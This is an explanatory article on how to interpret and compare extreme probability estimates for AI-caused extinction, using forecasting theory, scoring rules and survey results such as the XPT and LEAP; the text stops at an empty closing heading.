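# Extreme Probability Estimates for Superintelligence and Other Unprecedented Technologies

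## What a probability of an unprecedented event means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, and estimates of the chance that it destroys humanity run from far below one in a million to near certainty, even among people who have thought hard about it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but a forecaster of superintelligence, or of any other unprecedented technology, has no past cases to count. A figure like 5% or 0.0001% still means something here, but its meaning needs explaining, as does the size of the gap between two numbers that both look small.

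### Three separate events

A single figure for "the risk from AI" could be the probability of any of three claims: that someone will build superintelligence, that someone will build it by a given date, or that it will cause human extinction. The chance of arrival by 2050 cannot exceed the chance of arrival by 2100, which cannot exceed the chance of arrival at any time. The chance of extinction from superintelligence equals the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Someone who gives 80% to arrival and 5% to extinction given arrival therefore gets 4% for extinction. Someone who agrees on the 80% but gives 0.01% to extinction given arrival gets 0.008%, which is 500 times lower.

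Real forecasters split in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an interview with the economist Ezra Karger about a forecasting tournament, describes AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with top records in forecasting contests) who all thought "powerful AI" highly likely. But the two groups' average estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight. Some surveys ask instead about "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. To be coherent, a forecaster's estimate for existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their estimate for extinction alone.

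### Credence, and how to measure it

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the idea with a coin that has landed but is hidden under someone's hand. The result is fixed, but "50% heads" still makes sense because it describes the speaker's ignorance and willingness to bet at even odds.

Some people doubt that one-off events have probabilities. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) names John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes as doubters. The paper also gives the usual reply, which is that every event is unique in some respect and joins a series only once somebody decides which other cases resemble it.

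In *The philosophy of statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) describes a way to measure belief in an event without a series of similar events. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a ball at random from an urn of N balls, R of them red, and to adjust the number of red balls until drawing a red one seems as likely as the event. The reader's credence in the event is then R/N. With a million balls in the urn, a credence of 1% corresponds to 10,000 red balls, and a credence of one in a million corresponds to a single red ball. Lindley acknowledges that people find this difficult, but he asks for patience with measuring uncertainty, since people believed there was a distance to the moon before they knew how to measure it.

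Decision analysts sometimes replace the urn with a wheel of fortune and adjust its coloured section until the expert has no preference between betting on the spin and betting on the event. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, warns that the wheel fails for very small probabilities because experts can hardly tell one very thin section from another.

Credence can also be measured by betting. A person's credence in an event is p if they would either buy or sell, for p units of value, a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this analysis to Bruno de Finetti. Odds of 99 to 1 against an event therefore correspond to a credence of 1%. Betting prices also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose somebody gives 30% to superintelligence arriving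 by 2050, 30% to its arriving later, and only 50% to its arriving at all. A trader can sell this person bets that pay one dollar on each of the first two outcomes, for 30 cents each, and buy from them a one-dollar bet on the third for 50 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Bets are a poor measure of a person's probability when the event changes what the prize is worth. In Lindley's example, a prize of £10,000 for correctly betting on a nuclear explosion within 50 miles is worth little to a winner who is fleeing the radiation. Extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution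 is to ask what price a person would consider fair, whether or not anyone trades at it, or to return to the urn comparison and leave prizes out.

Evidence also suggests that probabilities for unique events can be informative. Mellers, Tetlock and their team ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 geopolitical events. When researchers rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to seven evenly spaced values, as if the forecasters had chosen from a short list of verbal labels, the average error of the forecasts grew by about 10%. So the difference between, say, 20% and 30% was informative. The tournaments offer no comparable evidence for differences among millionths.

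Words convey probabilities less clearly than numbers do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put its chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than that. "Very unlikely" is even more ambiguous, since it can describe both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

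### Odds, log-odds and the weight of evidence

The percentage scale is misleading for very small probabilities because it puts 1% and one in a million less than one point apart, about as close as 50% and 51%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

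| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.0 |

On a logarithmic scale where each step is a factor of ten, one in a million and 1% are four steps apart, while 50% and 51% are less than a fiftieth of a step apart. Renooij suggests that experts may find odds or log-odds easier to use for rare events because these formats avoid very small numbers. She adds, however, that people naturally think on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one.

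Log-odds matter because evidence works by multiplying odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Raising a probability from one in a million to 1% means raising the odds from 1:999,999 to 1:99, a factor of about 10,100. This requires evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A medical test would provide evidence of that strength if it detected every case of a disease and gave a false positive for only one healthy person in 10,000.

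Four weaker findings, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would have the same combined effect if each bears on the claim independently of the others. Four newspaper articles that quote the same scientist count for little more than one. Similarly, to go from 1% down to one in a million, a person needs evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. If two people have read the same papers and one reports 1% while the other reports one in a million, they must have started far apart, interpreted the papers very differently, or both. A person who starts at exactly zero cannot move, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

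### Calibration, resolution and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 90% of the events given a 90% probability should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 1% about superintelligence is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If rain falls on 30 days out of 100 in a town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. At a conference that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) covered, the psychologist Philip Tetlock named calibration and resolution as the two properties that good forecasting depends on.

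Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes. Forecasters most often measure it with the Brier score, (p−o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score.) Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% every day averages 0.21. Suppose a rival says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. The rival is also perfectly calibrated but has some resolution as well, and averages 0.15.

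Another forecaster says 70% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it rained after every 70% forecast and after none of the 20% forecasts, but is still the most accurate of the group, with a score of 0.055. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits the philosopher James M. Joyce with the general point that one set of credences can be better calibrated than another even though the other gives a higher probability to every truth and a lower one to every falsehood.

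### Two ways to score a forecast

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are again better. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that when the scores for many independent events are added, the total depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

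Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p−q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q. A rule that used the absolute difference between p and o would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed 30% would get the best expected score by stating 0%.

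The two rules treat small probabilities very differently. Let one forecaster give an event 1 in 1,000 and another give it 1 in 1,000,000.

| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |

If the event does not happen, both forecasters score almost perfectly under either rule. If it does happen, the Brier score still hardly separates them, because both receive nearly the maximum penalty of 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It grows by 6.9 each time the forecast probability falls by a factor of 1,000, and it is infinite for a forecast of zero.

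Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this disqualifies the Brier score. In his example, an event happens one time in ten. One forecaster always says 0%, another always says 25%, and the Brier score gives the better score to the one who said 0%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, explain that the Brier score measures absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score measures relative ones. They recommend choosing between them by how dangerous overconfidence would be in the use at hand. By that standard, the logarithmic score suits catastrophes. Human extinction, however, would leave nobody to compute the scores in the right-hand half of the table. People could only ever compute those in the left-hand half, where forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 score nearly the same.

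### Why tiny probabilities are almost untestable

Forecasters can instead be judged on other rare events that leave survivors, but this takes a great many events. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 cases would show which of two earthquake forecasts was better when the forecasts differed by a factor of three, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. Although the first forecast predicts about ten earthquakes and the second about three, the data would not show which was better 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score if the true probability was 1 in 1,000. If it was 1 in 3,000, the failure rate was about 85% under both scores.

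A rule of thumb from medicine is that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed the rule to surgeons who had seen no deaths in their series of operations and were tempted to call the risk zero. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials, which is (1−e)ⁿ if the true rate is e. Setting that equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−e) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small e, ln(1−e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n.

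The same calculation applies to a forecaster who has called many events practically impossible and has never been wrong. Thirty such forecasts without a miss are consistent with an error rate as high as 10%, and 3,000 with a rate as high as one in 1,000. To support an error rate of one in a million from the record alone, the forecaster needs about three million comparable forecasts without a miss, which would take more than 8,000 years at one a day. Pooling people does not help much. The Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts, but they concerned only some 500 events, and 500 independent events without a miss would lower the bound only to 0.6%. It is also unclear whether forecasts about elections and treaties are comparable with forecasts about superintelligence.

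The bound uses only the count, but other knowledge can justify a much lower probability. Someone who knows that a lottery has sold a million tickets can put one ticket's chance at one in a million without any record of past draws. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for using all such background information in the starting probability, and warns that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions. A one-in-a-million estimate for extinction from superintelligence may therefore be right, but it has to rest on knowledge of how the world works, because no forecaster's track record is long enough to support it.

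## How far the estimates differ

Estimates are easiest to compare when people have answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, arranged this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The eightfold gap that Ezra Karger described to 80,000 Hours comes from this tournament. According to the institute's summary, written with Bridget Williams, the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's posts reverses those two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so they must have been the larger group.

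Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, and each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well, as it explained in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

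The median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction were as follows.

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between the groups' estimates grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 percentage points for 2100, but the ratio between them falls from 200 to 8. The groups therefore disagree more about the distant future in percentage points, and more about the near future in relative terms.

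The groups also disagreed proportionally more about extinction than about lesser disasters. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity from any cause and not only AI, at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

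### Eleven orders of magnitude

Most of the disagreement is between people in the same group, so medians conceal it. The organisers published the individual answers. About half of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 clump near zero on an ordinary percentage scale but spread out on a logarithmic one. The highest answer is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

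The figure of eleven orders of magnitude excludes participants who answered exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. A chart can plot their answers at an arbitrary tiny value, such as one in a quadrillion, but nobody knows whether they meant "impossible" or only "too small to bother with". If they meant zero literally, the ratio between the highest and lowest answers is infinite. Any standard deviation calculated without their answers probably understates the spread.

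A range also depends on just two people's answers, so one eccentric answer can stretch it by several orders of magnitude. In the XPT, though, the low answers came from more than one person. The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave an even lower figure for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 19,000 times Thorstad's figure.

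The AI experts' estimates varied less. Two of the 29 who answered gave figures far below everyone else's, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The estimates of 15 specialists in existential risk in general differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. This is partly because a group of 15 is less likely than a group of 88 to include someone with an extreme view.

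People disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100. The AI experts' answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, and the existential-risk specialists, who had been fairly close together on 2100, were also far apart. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers also tended to cover a wider range on the logarithmic scale for 2030.

One likely reason is that probabilities cannot go above 100%. As estimates rise with a longer horizon, this limit brings them closer together, while very low estimates can differ by any factor. Another is that people have no practice with tiny probabilities. Somebody who thinks extinction within eight years is practically out of the question might write 0.01% or 0.0000001%, and have no experience to help them judge which is closer to what they believe. The format of the question can also change answers by several orders of magnitude. So a thousandfold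 difference between two very low forecasts doesn't always mean that two people see the world very differently, though a difference between 0.01% and 30% is much harder to explain in these ways.

### Newer estimates

The XPT closed shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are weak evidence of what people think now. The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the institute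 asks members of the public the same questions.

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives a very rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

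A forecast of what a panel will agree on can differ from a forecast of what will exist, because panelists may expect their colleagues to be too slow or too quick to admit that AGI has arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this kind of wording in an earlier LEAP question. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after readers raised the problem.

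The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. It used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. The question was about the size of AI's impact, so the rise does not show that panelists expected AGI sooner.

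The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about catastrophe. The event was that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for probabilities under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

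| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People who work on existential risk give higher numbers. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered diseases count as well. The figures also cover only invited attendees who agreed to share their answers.

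Well-known individuals often state their probability that AI will cause extinction or some comparable disaster, informally called "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20% but calls any such number "a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, gives no number but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

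In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Most other estimates run to around 2100 or have no date. Hubinger's runs to about 2036, which makes it a much stronger claim than 10% by 2100 would be.

| Who | Event | By | Estimate |
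|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | about 2036 | over 10% |
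| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2100 | 80% |

### What remains when the questions match

Much of the spread in published figures comes from comparing different events and dates. The summit attendees' median of 25% is 250,000 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.0001% for 2030, but about 66 times their 0.38% for 2100.

The events still differ, since the summit question also covers disempowerment and causes other than AI. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% and was mostly concerned about disempowerment. The two XPT groups, however, answered the same question about extinction from AI by 2100, and their estimates differ by a factor of eight. The summit and the XPT had different participants as well as different questions, so the lower XPT estimates can't be attributed entirely to the wording.

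The estimates depend on the severity of the event as much as on the date. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

Researchers also use the word "catastrophe" for very different things. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. Those experts put the chance above 10%. The most worrying category, dangerous AI capabilities, reaches 21.5% for 2025 to 2030 in a chart from the study that Scribner reproduces. LEAP's threshold is around 800 million deaths. The headlines "Experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe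 by 2030" and "Experts see a chance of one in a thousand" could therefore both be accurate.

Using the same definitions brings the medians of different groups much closer together, but individuals within a group remain almost as far apart. In the XPT, the 88 superforecasters were all given the same event, date and wording, and their answers still covered eleven orders of magnitude.

In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work together to find the questions that divided them. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't represent opinion in general, but confusion about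 the event or the date can hardly explain it.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

When forecasts vary, some of the variation comes from people being unsure, and some from people disagreeing with each other. Murphy and colleagues separated the two in the first three LEAP surveys. For quantities such as AI's share of electricity use, each panelist gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, from which the researchers could build a full distribution for each person. The total variance of everybody's distributions together is then the sum of two parts:

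total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

Disagreement between experts would make up none of the variation if they all gave identical distributions, and all of it if each were certain of a different number. Across the questions, disagreement made up 51% of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty made up 49%. So if the experts came to share the same mean forecast but each remained as unsure as before, about half of the variation would remain.

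Applying this split to extinction would be a mistake. LEAP's quantities have a range of possible values, but extinction either happens or doesn't, and a forecast of probability p for a yes-or-no event has a variance of p(1−p). Suppose half of a group gives 20% and the other half gives 0.12%, as the two camps of the smaller project did. The group's average is 10.06%, and the total variance is 0.1006 × 0.8994, or about 0.090. Each half is 0.0994 away from the average, so disagreement contributes 0.0994², or about 0.010. This is only 11% of the total, even though the two probabilities differ 170-fold. Like the Brier score, variance depends on absolute differences, so even large ratios between small probabilities barely affect it.

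A related method can help show whether people disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disputes over AI's economic impact are mainly about the pace of progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by asking economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were by 2030, and what they expected to happen to the US economy in each case.

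Their appendix has an invented example of what Cunningham's view would look like in the data. One forecaster expects growth of 8% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Another expects 6% and 2.4%. They roughly agree about the effects of AI, but the first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the second only 10%, so their overall forecasts are 4.4% and about 2.8%. In this example, 89% of the total variance comes from the difference between scenarios.

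In their actual answers, the economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But differences between the scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variance in their forecasts of economic growth in 2050. Disagreement between economists about the same scenario accounted for about 19%, and each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario accounted for the remaining 75% or so. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounted for about 40% of the variance and differences between scenarios for about 4%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and much less about whether it will arrive soon.

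The evidence for the words "highly capable" is weaker than for the rest of that conclusion. About 12 of the 19 points of disagreement about growth come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may simply differ about population, investment and government policy. The rapid scenario contributes the other 7, which is still a lot for a scenario that the average economist gives a 14% chance. The method also assumes that everyone pictured each scenario in much the same way.

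The extinction estimates suggest something similar, although extinction is a very different outcome from economic growth. In a separate survey of XPT superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. The LEAP experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Both effects are large, but much smaller than the 170-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants in the smaller project. If the sceptics raised their estimate by the same factor as the XPT superforecasters, and the concerned participants did not change theirs, the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of almost 40. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about what happens after very capable AI exists.

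## When a probability near 0 or 1 can be justified

Some superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below one in five million, while Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI disaster at 99.99%. No track record could support either number, so neither can be more reliable than the argument behind it.

### Alexander's case against one in a million

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a widely read case against assigning very small probabilities in two essays of August 2015. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had criticised effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) for donating to prevent an AI catastrophe. Matthews was attacking an argument based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives. If so, even a minute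 cut in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving a billion people today. Matthews objected that nobody knows how much a donation reduces the risk. A $1,000 donation might reduce it by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it an excellent use of money, or by a number with so many more zeros (10⁻⁶⁶ by Alexander's count in one essay, 10⁻⁶⁷ in the other) that the donation would be worthless.

Matthews's number is the difference one donation makes, not the probability of superintelligence or extinction. Thornley (2026) draws the same distinction in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, because a person's chance of averting a catastrophe can be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely.

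Alexander objected to the size of Matthews's number, 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a tornado picking up a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. A meteorite then hits the researcher, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper later reports that a presidential election between Trump and Sanders has ended in a tie and that the researcher has won the Powerball lottery for the second week in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, so a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ means the donation is ten times less likely to help than this story is to come true. Matthews presumably meant only "very unlikely", and a writer can add ten zeros at that scale without noticing a difference.

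The second essay on Slate Star Codex discussed numbers that sound more reasonable. The Global Priorities Project had published an online calculator in which users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01%. Some readers wanted much lower options, including one who put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". A claim that such AI will arrive is much harder to dismiss than a claim about extinction.

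Alexander argued that a probability commits a person to a rate of error. Someone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance should expect to be wrong about once in a million statements of the same kind. At 25 statements to a page, a million would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. The forecaster would have to fill those books with predictions about the next century of technology and get only about one wrong.

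Alexander then argued that people do not come close to this rate. He reported that in psychological experiments, people who claim a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. He added that predictions about what technology will never do have an especially poor record, even when leading experts make them.

Experts also disagreed with the commenter. Alexander cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which highly cited AI researchers gave human-level AI within a century a probability above 70%. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following, and existential catastrophe a 10% chance if human-level AI arrives. Alexander multiplied all three and got about 4% for catastrophe. As he reports the figures, though, the 10% is conditional only on human-level AI, so the 50% should be left out, which gives 7%. Either way, the commenter disputed the 70%, giving human-level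 AI a probability some 700,000 times lower than the researchers did.

Alexander's last premise was that an estimate has to include the chance that the whole approach behind it is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that geneticists learn to produce people far cleverer than anyone who has lived, and a 1% chance that those people could then build human-level AI within the century. This route alone would have a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times the commenter's total, and Alexander thought the commenter had probably never considered it. He also described investment bankers who put the chance that their trading strategy would miss its targets in a given year at 1 in 10¹³⁵. The strategy failed the next year, during the financial crisis of 2007.

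A survey of readers of the website Less Wrong gives some evidence of the same habit. Of about 1,400 respondents, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that the galaxy contains other intelligent life, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that it does not. Whichever group is wrong, at least 80 of these 250 people are mistaken, an error rate of at least 32%, though each put their chance of being wrong at 0.1% or less. This is weaker evidence than 80 mistakes on separate questions would be, because everyone in the wrong group made the same mistake on one question.

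The commenter's estimate now looks much worse than it did in 2015. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. But the test of a million predictions is incomplete, because somebody has to decide which statements are of the same kind. Alexander accepted that a million statements that a named person will not win the lottery are easy to get right. His argument therefore depends on showing that forecasts about AI are more like hard quiz questions than lottery tickets.

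### What happens when people feel certain

The error rates that Alexander quoted appear to come from experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977. In his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Scott Plous introduces them by asking how often people are right when virtually certain. In one experiment, participants chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and stated the probability that they had chosen correctly. In another, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right.

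| Stated odds of being right | Error rate that these odds imply | Actual error rate for causes of death |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% down to 0.0001% | 10% to 15% |

Alexander's error rates differ somewhat, probably because the rates varied between experiments. They are 20% for people who were 99% sure, 15% for odds of 100,000 to 1 and 5% for a million to one. Even 5% is 50,000 times the error rate that odds of a million to one imply. The participants seem to have meant the odds they wrote, since 39 of the 42 people the researchers asked agreed to stake money on answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1.

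Critics of this research, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in the 1990s, have argued that part of the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. For example, a sensible person asked whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and who knows only that Islamabad is a capital, will choose Islamabad because capitals are usually bigger than other cities. Hyderabad is in fact larger. If experimenters pick many questions because the answers are surprising, people whose rules of thumb work well in daily life will look overconfident. This objection fits another finding of the same research, that overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on very easy ones.

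Random error can also look like overconfidence. Suppose participants give 1,180 answers, of which 1,000 are pure guesses and 180 are things they know. They correctly give odds of a million to one for everything they know. For 2% of the guesses, however, someone misreads the question or misunderstands the scale and writes a million to one by accident. Half of those 20 answers will be wrong. The experimenters will then find 10 errors among 200 answers given at a million to one, an error rate of 5%, even though nobody holds an overconfident belief. Slips at the top of the scale can only make people look too sure, because there is no room to err in the other direction.

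This objection is a better defense of the participants than of their estimates. A reader who sees "one in a million" cannot tell whether it reflects knowledge or a slip, so the chance of a slip is a reason to discount the estimate. But the experiments do not show that every one-in-a-million estimate should be treated as 5%, because that rate comes from questions with two possible answers, where someone who knew nothing would be right half the time.

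Some people avoid overconfidence. Plous lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, all of whom soon learn whether they were right. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Fischhoff contrasts well-calibrated rain forecasters with the political experts Philip Tetlock studied, who were often wrong when they felt sure.

Technical experts who don't get that kind of feedback are more likely to be overconfident. NASA had put the risk of a space shuttle launch disaster at one in 100,000, or about one accident in 270 years of daily launches, before Challenger broke apart in 1986 on the 25th shuttle mission. Forecasters of superintelligence are closer to NASA's position than to the weather forecaster's, because they cannot check any outcome of the kind they are predicting.

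### Famous claims of impossibility

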